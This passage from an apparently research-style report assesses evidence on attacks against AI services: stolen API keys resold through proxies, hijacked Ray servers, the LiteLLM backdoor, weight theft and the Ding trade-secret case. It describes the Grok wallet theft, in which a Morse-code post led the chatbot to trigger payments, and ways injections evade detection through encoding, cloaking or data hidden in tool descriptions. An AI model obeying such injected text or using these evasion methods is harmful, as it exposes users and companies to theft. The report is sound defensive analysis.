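Other attackers tried to make money in different ways. Elzer and colleagues recorded attempts to run cryptocurrency mining software and to copy cloud passwords from files on the server. Another 27 requests were attempts to change a model's instructions so that it would ask users for a Bitcoin donation. On its own decoy, the internet company Akamai captured a program that combined a cryptocurrency miner with a backdoor for controlling the machine. Most of these attacks would also make sense against servers with no AI on them, because neither mining cryptocurrency nor stealing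 passwords depends on what the language model can do.

Some attackers did want to use the model. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* reports that visitors to its decoys tried to run their own AI agents through them at the owner's expense. One agent was a hacking tool aimed at a live website. Zenity Labs also saw attempts to exploit flaws within a day of their publication. Its decoys included fake agents as well as model servers and were spread across several cloud providers and regions, so it should have seen a wider range of attacks than the Ollama studies did. But Zenity Labs, which sells security for AI agents, published no counts, so its report can't show how common these attacks are.

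Simple decoys probably understate how often attackers would exploit a real server. Someone looking for free computing power will leave when a server repeats prepared answers or can't solve a problem that a real model could. Elzer and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by having two of their four decoys remember earlier requests and answer simple questions correctly, but an attacker with a serious task would still have noticed that they were decoys.

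Elzer and colleagues also identified no indirect prompt injections against their decoys. This is weak evidence that office assistants don't face them, because the decoys had no inbox, documents or web browser, which is how such injections normally arrive.

### Attacks that leave no public trace

Google and Khodayari et al. both report that attempts at data theft are rare on the public web. But both teams searched Common Crawl for similar phrases, so they would tend to miss the same attacks. Khodayari et al. acknowledge that they may have missed injections that were disguised, worded in a new way or written in other languages, and that their method can't find instructions inside images. Some of the text on the scam page that Unit 42 found was encoded, or was assembled by a program after the page loaded. A phrase search would miss those parts, although it might still find the page through its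 plainer instructions.

A site can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and a normal page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The archive lacks most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers. Google says that people have observed prompt injections on social media and that it plans to study them separately.

Web scans also miss email and private documents, which is a more serious gap. An attack like EchoLeak arrives in one company's mailbox and never appears on a public page, though the email provider, the company and the assistant's supplier may have records of it. Herley's economics would also predict that the most carefully targeted attacks use these private channels, because an attacker who has researched one valuable company has no reason to publish the instructions. The lack of sophisticated data-theft prompts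 on public websites is therefore weak evidence that nobody is sending them by email.

Even the company under attack can have trouble detecting a successful attack. The credential-stealing program sent to Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy would have hidden its results in a tool's description and returned them in a normal reply, so a company that looked only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed it. Similarly, if an assistant leaks a file through a message it is allowed to send, the log may record only that it sent a message.

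The companies that run AI assistants can best fill this gap, because they can compare what an assistant read with what it did next. They could publish how many emails, documents and web pages their assistants processed, how many of these contained injections, and how often an assistant then took an action the user hadn't requested. These figures would leave out injections the company failed to recognize, but they would measure attempts and successes on the same systems.

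## Case reports of attacks for money, computing power and data

Web scans and decoys show what attackers attempt. Case reports can show what attackers gained and what victims lost, provided that a real attacker targeted a real victim and that the victim, a court or an investigator from outside the victim's organization confirmed the attack. Most of these investigators work for companies that sell security, so they have a reason to make an attack sound important. Reports that don't meet these conditions can still reveal prices and methods, but their loss figures are usually estimates.

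### Stolen access to models

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, after its researchers saw someone use stolen cloud credentials to look for AI models. The thief had taken the credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The thief also had a program that could check credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig saw signs of software that shares a pool of accounts among many users, and concluded that the thief planned to sell access.

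Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Amazon's cloud let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Anthropic's Claude 2, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. Someone who ran the model at that limit all day in four of Amazon's regions would spend

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This figure is a worst-case estimate rather than an actual bill. Sysdig named no victim and described the logging in "our setup", which suggests that the account was a decoy.

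Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day, because newer models cost more to run. It also reported that most of the 85,000 requests made with stolen access arrived within three hours on one day in July, and that about 95% of the prompts were role-play, much of it sexual. One user, a student at a Russian university, was working on a project about chatbots. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia, so some of the demand came from people who couldn't easily buy access legally.

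Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) includes usage figures from a seller who ran a proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests to AI models using a pool of keys hidden from them. Access cost $30 for 30 days. In four and a half days, customers used 2.2 billion tokens. The proxy's counter valued these at $21,868 by pricing every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig averaged the input and output prices and got almost $50,000.

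The lower figure is probably more accurate. An average request used about 16,700 tokens, and most of those were probably input, because chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. Even at the lower figure, the seller would have needed about 4,800 subscribers to pay for the usage instead of stealing it. Only 18 people were using the proxy when Sysdig captured the data.

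The seller's profit margin depends on what the keys cost, which is unknown. If the seller got them for almost nothing, most of each $30 was profit. Just over 80% of the usage, by value, went through Amazon accounts, and the pool held only one Amazon key at the time, so one victim may have been losing about $3,900 a day, unless the seller replaced the key during that period. Sysdig didn't identify any of the keys' owners.

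By 2026, confirmed losses had passed Sysdig's worst case. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports findings from several LLMjacking cases that its incident-response business, Mandiant, worked on that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

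The most expensive known case involved a resale service called Jet Night. Someone who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, running up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. Jet Night sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the victim probably lost far more than the thieves earned. Google's researchers think the service can be profitable only with stolen keys.

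They also found that one group of criminals breaks into companies, while another collects the stolen access and resells it. This division of labor emerged within about two and a half years of Sysdig's first report. Criminals already knew how to steal and trade cloud credentials, so they only had to add the resale service.

Stolen AI access is also easier to make money from than a stolen bank password. A provider can't take back text that a model has already generated, and the seller doesn't need money mules because willing customers make small payments. The main difficulty is keeping the service running. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the intrusions and cancelled their keys.

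This business doesn't depend on one provider dominating the market. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a developer of proxy software added support for it the next day, and Sysdig found one proxy that already held 55 DeepSeek keys. Adding a provider takes only a small change to existing software, so even a new one with few customers can be worth the effort. But DeepSeek was attracting a lot of attention at the time, so its popularity may have influenced the choice.

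A low price doesn't prove that a seller uses stolen keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a reseller that charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model that cost $1.12 through the official service. But anyone can download GLM's weights and run the model on rented servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes silver.inc, a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, and links it to a campaign that produced 35,000 attack sessions. All of those sessions were on decoys, so they don't confirm that anyone lost money.

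Small companies may find it harder to absorb the charges. In February 2026, someone with a stolen key used $82,314 worth of Google's Gemini models in 48 hours. The key's owner normally spent $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* identifies the victim as a team of three developers in Mexico and reports their claim that Google had offered no reduction. The story comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, so the victim's own account is the only evidence that the case meets the test.

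A thread on Google's developer forum, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, concerns a key that a company created in 2018 for Google Maps. People in the thread blame Google for letting old Maps keys run Gemini by default. The complaint is unverified, but if it is accurate, the key became far more valuable to thieves without its owner doing anything.

Criminals have also started selling tools that depend on stolen AI access. One seller offers a hacking program that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys, so the keys' owners pay for attacks on other people. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company that found the advertisement, could not verify this.

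### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in a US federal court in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139. The group allegedly used customers' credentials, found in public sources, to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the group then bypassed the service's safety measures and resold access, with detailed instructions for making illicit images. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* lists nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities among the results.

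In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named the main developers of the group's tools. They live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the case, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

The complaint contains allegations by Microsoft, which is both the victim and the plaintiff, rather than a court's findings. The Record reported that after Microsoft seized the group's website, some suspected members wrote to the company to blame others. Those messages would support the claim that the group existed, but the information about them also comes from Microsoft.

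Storm-2139 needed more than stolen keys, because the service would normally refuse to make such images. The group was selling a way around the restrictions as well as access to the model. Customers who wanted the forbidden images couldn't have got them by paying Microsoft full price. Jet Night's buyers could have bought a similar subscription legally, and seem to have been attracted by the discount.

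### Hijacked Ray servers

Thieves can also take over the machines on which companies run their own AI software. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers, accepts commands without requiring a password. Its developers have left this unchanged because they expect owners to keep Ray on a protected network, but some owners leave it open to the internet.

De Yeager's *ShadowRay 2.0* dates the first wave of attacks on these servers from September 2023 to March 2024. IBM's 2025 report of a campaign against a widely used AI framework may refer to that wave. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in an Oligo Security report with the same main title, describe a second campaign, which they discovered in November 2025. Those attackers exploited the same weakness two years after it entered the CVE catalogue, as Allodi and colleagues' model would predict.

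The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency. Wiz, another cloud security company, found that they limited their mining to about 60% of a machine's processing power so the owner wouldn't notice a slowdown. They also shut down other criminals' mining programs, which suggests several groups were competing for the same servers. Besides mining, they copied passwords, source code, AI models and datasets, and used the captured machines to search for more Ray servers.

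The miners were more restrained than the Jet Night supplier, who made half a million calls in less than eight hours. A miner earns a little every hour and so benefits from staying hidden. Someone with a stolen key has customers waiting and may lose the key at any moment, so they have reason to use it quickly. Mining losses are also harder to measure. If a company pays a fixed price for its machines, an intruder who uses their spare capacity adds little or nothing to the bill.

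### Credentials and customer data

IBM saw more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins for sale in 2025, the largest known collection of stolen chatbot accounts. They fail the selection test because the listings don't show that anyone had used them. A personal login is also worth much less to a reseller than a company's key, because a chatbot subscription has usage limits while a company's account may allow very large charges. Sysdig found programs that sort stolen OpenAI keys by subscription level and remaining quota, so criminals evidently care about this difference.

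Criminals can collect many more valuable credentials by backdooring a popular software package. On 24 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that these versions searched for cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to other machines. OpenSourceMalware, one of the research groups that found the malicious code, says the code ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

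Paganini puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at over 95 million a month, or an average of about 400,000 every three hours. The malicious versions were available for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, about 12% of the usual number. Many users may have set their systems to keep installing an older version, which delays security fixes but would have protected them in this case.

Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, confirmed the attack. It traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. TeamPCP may have chosen LiteLLM because companies that use it tend to have valuable keys, which would show a deliberate interest in AI systems. It may also have attacked LiteLLM simply because the compromised scanner gave it a way in.

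Criminals can also distribute malware through plug-in registries. In a campaign called FakeGit, they created roughly 7,600 fraudulent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. More than 800 posed as agent skills or MCP servers to appear in public AI registries. The rest used other disguises, so AI tools seem to have been one lure among many. Help Net Security's report on Bitsight's findings doesn't identify a victim who lost anything through one of the fake AI tools.

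The largest data theft in this group began with Drift, an AI website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. Each connection uses an OAuth token, which lets one program act inside another without a password. According to Google, attackers stole these tokens and used them to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025.

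Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though fewer may have lost data. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day. Google later found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email service, which gave them limited access to some customers' Google accounts.

The attackers' identity is disputed. Field Effect, a security company, reports that Google linked the theft to a group probably based in China, while the ShinyHunters extortion group separately claimed responsibility. Criminals could have sold the data or demanded money to keep it private, while attackers working for a state may have found the records useful without selling them.

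According to published accounts, the attackers used the permissions that customers had given Drift and did not need to fool the chat agent. A simple contact form with the same permissions would have been just as useful to them.

### Money from an AI-controlled wallet

The best-known theft through an AI agent happened in May 2026. Bankr, a service that lets people manage cryptocurrency by posting instructions to a bot on the social network X, had automatically created a wallet for xAI's chatbot, Grok. Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI managed the wallet and that Grok's X account had complete control of it.

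BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave Grok's wallet an NFT, a digital collectible that unlocked the wallet's ability to transfer money. The attacker then posted a Morse code message to Grok, and Bankr's bot sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a little-traded cryptocurrency.

Press estimates of the theft range from $150,000 to $200,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives $174,000, close to the widely repeated figure of $175,000. Bankr's founder, the most direct source, put the loss at about $150,000. The thief may not have been able to collect the full amount, because the price of a little-traded cryptocurrency can change quickly and selling 3 billion units at once could push it down.

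The thief also gave most of the money back. Bankr said about 80% had been returned and the rest was in dispute. AMBCrypto gives a range of 80% to 88%, but notes that official statements had not fully confirmed it. If 80% of $150,000 came back, the thief kept about $30,000. Live Bitcoin News also cites a confirmation by Grok, but this was a post by the chatbot rather than a statement by xAI.

This prompt injection exploited both Grok and Bankr's payment bot. Decoding a message is normal work for a chatbot, but it became dangerous here because Bankr's bot treated Grok's public posts as payment orders. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* recommends spending limits, a list of approved recipients and human confirmation. Any of these could have reduced or prevented the loss without changing the model.

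The selection rule requires an attacker because large losses can also happen without one. A bot belonging to an OpenAI developer had earlier misread a request and sent a stranger cryptocurrency worth $250,000, more than was lost in the Grok theft. Live Bitcoin News attributes the transfer to a coding error.

### What the attacks needed

By the end of 2026, at least seven cases had a real attacker, a real victim and some form of confirmation, counting Mandiant's investigations as one case. A weakness is specific to AI if it exists because a model interprets text or images, as in prompt injection and jailbreaks. By this definition, Ray's missing password check is an ordinary weakness in software that runs AI.

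| Case | Layer attacked | Entry method | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss | Confirmation | Weakness peculiar to AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant's LLMjacking cases, 2026 | Accounts | Mostly stolen cloud credentials | Model access to resell | Up to $1 million | Investigator | No |
| Developers in Mexico, 2026 | Account | Stolen key | Free use of models | $82,314 in charges | Victim's own post | No |
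| Storm-2139, 2024 | Accounts and model restrictions | Credentials found in public | Model access to resell | Unknown | Victim's lawsuit | In part |
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | AI software on companies' servers | Open servers | Cryptocurrency, credentials, models | Unknown | Security companies | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Software package | Poisoned release | Credentials | Unknown | Maintainer | No |
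| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Accounts | Stolen tokens | Customer data | Over 700 organizations potentially affected | Victim and investigator | No |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Model and its tools | Prompt injection | About $150,000 before returns | About $30,000 if 80% came back | Bankr's founder | Yes |

Five of the seven attacks needed only a stolen credential, an open server or a poisoned package. Storm-2139 also had to get around the model's restrictions, and only the Grok theft depended on prompt injection from the start.

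The attacks in the excluded reports also used ordinary methods. The first LLMjacker Sysdig reported used stolen credentials, the campaign Cohen and Fogel described looked for open servers, and FakeGit relied on people installing malware. The selection rule therefore doesn't explain why ordinary methods are so common in the table.

A more likely explanation is that stealing credentials takes less effort. Thieves already had tools for finding and testing cloud credentials before AI models became expensive enough to resell. AI increased the value of each stolen key (v in the profit formula) without requiring a new way to steal it, so F stayed low. An attacker who can already take a company's key has little reason to spend weeks learning to manipulate its assistant, particularly if the assistant can't send money.

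But the Grok theft suggests that attackers will use prompt injection when it is the easiest way to get what they want. The thief didn't need a password because the wallet accepted orders through public posts. There may be few such cases because few agents could make payments without approval. If so, these thefts should become more common as companies give agents more authority, but one theft is too little evidence to estimate how quickly.

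The exact proportion means little. Mandiant's investigations take up one row, and listing them separately would lower the share of cases that needed an AI weakness. The seven cases also aren't a random sample of attacks, because they include only attacks that became public.

### Which cases become public

Security companies tend to investigate and publish the attacks that their products are supposed to stop. Cohen and Fogel's report ends by describing how their employer, Pillar Security, can protect customers from the campaign they discovered. This commercial interest affects which attacks they look for and how they describe them, but it doesn't make their observations false. Google has a less obvious conflict of interest. It sells incident response through Mandiant, but it also sells the cloud and AI services that thieves abuse, so it may prefer to emphasize customers' lost credentials over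 its own decisions about spending limits.

Many victims have good reasons to stay silent. A large company that admits to a breach may worry customers and investors, and it can often pay the bill or negotiate privately, whereas a small company that can't pay may need publicity to get a refund. The Mexican developers posted on Reddit partly because the charges threatened to bankrupt them. Named victims may therefore be smaller, on average, than the companies that lose the most.

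Novel attacks also get more attention. Several cryptocurrency sites covered the Grok theft in detail, although the thief seems to have kept only about $30,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) is an AI-generated incident-database entry based on press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm the theft. Someone who counted articles and database entries could mistake one theft for several.

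News coverage can exaggerate ordinary attacks too. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that businesses can run up $100,000 bills in minutes. In the passage it quotes, Google says only that one group "quickly" ran up charges of that size.

Finally, victims notice some attacks more easily than others. An $82,000 charge appears on the bill, but an assistant that leaks a file in a permitted email may leave nothing unusual to see. Public reports would therefore underrepresent thefts through prompt injection. Novelty has the opposite effect, because a confirmed theft through prompt injection is more likely to make the news than another stolen key. Without data on the cases that victims miss or keep private, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

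## Theft of model weights and trade secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model for as long as they like, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, whereas a stolen API key works only until its owner cancels it. Developers also have trade secrets, such as training methods and data-centre designs, that would help a rival build its next model. Few ordinary criminals could use the weights or secrets themselves, so the main suspects are rival companies and states.

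### What each secret is worth

The US research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs but still needs chips to run the model and its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens. That is plenty for an intelligence agency, but divided among China's population it is only about 140 tokens per person.

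*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, compares stolen weights with stolen methods. Weights give the thief one model, while a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. A thief who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have made all their own later language models more useful. But a method is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, unless the thief can sell it to someone who has these resources.

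| What the thief takes | What it makes possible | What else the thief needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Running or adapting the model immediately | Chips and the model's architecture |
| Training code and methods | Training better or cheaper models | Chips, data and engineers |
| Training data | Training on the same material | Chips, methods and engineers |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Building similar infrastructure | Manufacturers, money and engineers |
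| Research plans | Copying a rival's priorities | A research team able to act on them |

The cost of training a model as capable as a stolen one falls quickly. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took $100 million of computing to train would cost about $35 million a year later and $12.5 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Only someone who knows the new algorithms, however, could train the model at the lower price.

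A stolen model also falls behind as the leading developers train new ones. These developers have increased the computing used for training about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made that computing about three times as effective each year. At those rates, the newest models a year after a theft would be trained with about 15 times as much effective computing as the stolen one.

How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants. A company selling a chatbot needs a model close to the best available. A spy agency that uses a model to write exploits can keep using an old one as long as it still works. Someone who wants to practise attacks on a private copy of a rival's assistant needs the version that customers are using.

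Valuable ideas can be easier to steal than model weights. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. This is why RAND recommends physical limits on the connections between the weights and the outside world. Such limits don't protect a method that an engineer can explain in a few sentences. Participants in a 2025 workshop for the later RAND report said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

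### A state's alternatives to theft

A state that wants a powerful model can pay domestic developers to train one, download open weights, or hire people who have built such models elsewhere.

Advanced chips and the knowledge to use them well can be harder for a state to get than the money to train a model. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations, five to ten times the reported cost of training GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms. A state short of chips therefore has a particular reason to want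 a rival's methods, which would let it do more with the chips it has.

Open weights reduce the benefit of theft. Suppose the best model anyone can download is nine months behind the best private one, and a stolen model is five months old when the thieves get it running. The thieves end up four months ahead of what they could have downloaded for free. If open models trail by only five months, the theft gives them no lead. Distillation can also reproduce some of a rival's capabilities without a break-in.

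Recruiting an engineer can be worth more than copying files, because the engineer knows how to use what is in them and remembers which experiments failed. Hiring is legal, and it becomes a crime only if the recruit brings the former employer's secrets, which the recruit may do without being asked.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The strongest public evidence of theft from an AI developer comes from the US criminal case against Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Less than a month after the uploads began, he received emails showing that Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, had offered him the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May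 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. The company wrote "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" about Google's computing platform in one of its documents.

The charges covered seven categories of trade secret, including the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, which probably includes confidential material that wasn't part of the charges.

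In January 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

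The espionage counts failed because of timing. Prosecutors based the theft charges on what Ding did between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, including his application late that year to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai. He also downloaded the files to his own laptop that December, but Chhabria said prosecutors had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

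MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says prosecutors never proved that Ding was working for China. But in an earlier ruling reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria held that the espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors had to show that when Ding took the files, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would.

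It is also unclear whether anyone in China gained anything from the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even a complete set of designs would have been of limited use to a new company without the money to build a large data centre.

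On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

The dispute over China's role continues. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and on 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a start-up program) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets. The sanctions probably had little effect on Zhisuan, because Ding's lawyers had already described it as defunct.

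Google was slow to discover the theft. According to the indictment, Google logged file transfers, used software to detect leaks and restricted the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them, including Ding. He copied the files' contents into a notes app before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload.

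### Leaked models

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports from March 2023 about a language model from Meta and from January 2024 about one from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak.

These leaks show that a developer can lose control of its weights, but we can't infer much from them about theft by states. Once a model is public, every rival can get it, so a state that wanted an advantage would keep its copy secret. The criminals who hijacked Ray servers also copied AI models, so attackers evidently don't need a state's resources to take weights from a badly protected machine.

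### CrowdStrike's 58%

Security companies' estimates cover many more intrusions than court cases do, but outsiders can check much less of the evidence. For April 2025 to March 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions into technology firms to "China-nexus adversaries", its term for attackers it links to China.

The total behind the 58% figure leaves out attacks by ordinary criminals, so the figure is not China's share of all attacks on these firms. It covers companies in computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, according to TechInformed, not AI developers specifically. Some of these companies may have been targeted because of their customers, since the report also says attackers wanted access to the companies that technology firms serve. CrowdStrike did not name the targeted companies,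 according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026).

CrowdStrike is also inconsistent about which intrusions it counted. In its blog, the percentage refers to "targeted" intrusions, but its podcast page, *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can't Build*, gives the same percentage for "interactive" intrusions, in which a person operates inside the victim's systems. An intrusion could be targeted but not interactive, or interactive but not targeted.

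According to the blog, the attribution rests on "observed targeting patterns". If that means CrowdStrike links a group to China partly because it attacks the kinds of company China is interested in, the finding that Chinese groups attack technology firms is partly circular. Analysts can also use stronger evidence, such as servers or custom software that a group has used before, but this can also mislead if groups share tools or imitate each other.

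Unattributed intrusions also make China's share uncertain. Suppose CrowdStrike traced 100 intrusions to states, 58 of them to China, and could not identify the state behind another 50. China's true share would be 39% if it carried out none of those 50 and 72% if it carried out all of them. CrowdStrike also counts only the intrusions it sees, and it sells protection against them.

CrowdStrike's claims about motive are weaker than its claims about who was responsible. In a press release, CrowdStrike (2026) says that the attackers want to steal AI capabilities they can't build fast enough themselves. The report is more cautious. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it describes the focus on technology firms as "likely" a response to Beijing's aim of technological self-sufficiency. That aim would also explain attacks on chip designers and software companies that have no frontier model. The Chinese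 embassy in Washington dismissed the report.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, about how someone might steal a model's weights. It identified 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories.

| Category | Methods | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software the victim hasn't updated |
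| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving access |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Getting data from hard-to-reach networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
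| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier that holds information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND also divides attackers into five classes by skills and resources. Irregular, the company of one of the report's co-authors, describes the classes in *Securing AI Model Weights* as ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states. The experts helped score how feasible each attack method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest.

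Each of the five security levels sets out the protection needed against the corresponding class of attacker. A defence against an attack method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. A company that wants to stop criminals but not the most capable states can therefore leave out the most expensive measures.

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, so the scores are not probabilities of stealing the weights. The experts also disagreed most about the two strongest classes of attacker, which matter most for state theft.

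In 2024 RAND said it wasn't feasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defences might take five years. It also listed urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access. By 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, which protect against weaker classes of attacker. This was their impression and was not based on an audit.

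Their report extends the framework to methods and know-how, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels. The experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, because an employee can reveal a method in casual conversation. The main remedy is to divide secrets so that few people know all of them. Dividing them would have limited what Ding could take, but he could still have taken the documents he needed for his job. At the highest levels, developers might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which could slow the research they are trying to protect.

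### Thefts that stay secret

As of October 2026, the Ding case, the two leaks and CrowdStrike's figures do not establish that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would be likely to become public.

Let p be the probability someone gives to a theft before considering whether it has come to light, and d the chance that a theft would have become public by now. If none has, and ignoring false reports, the probability falls to

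p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Someone who starts at 20% should lower their estimate to 2.4% if they think nine out of ten thefts would become public, but only to 18.4% if they think one in ten would.

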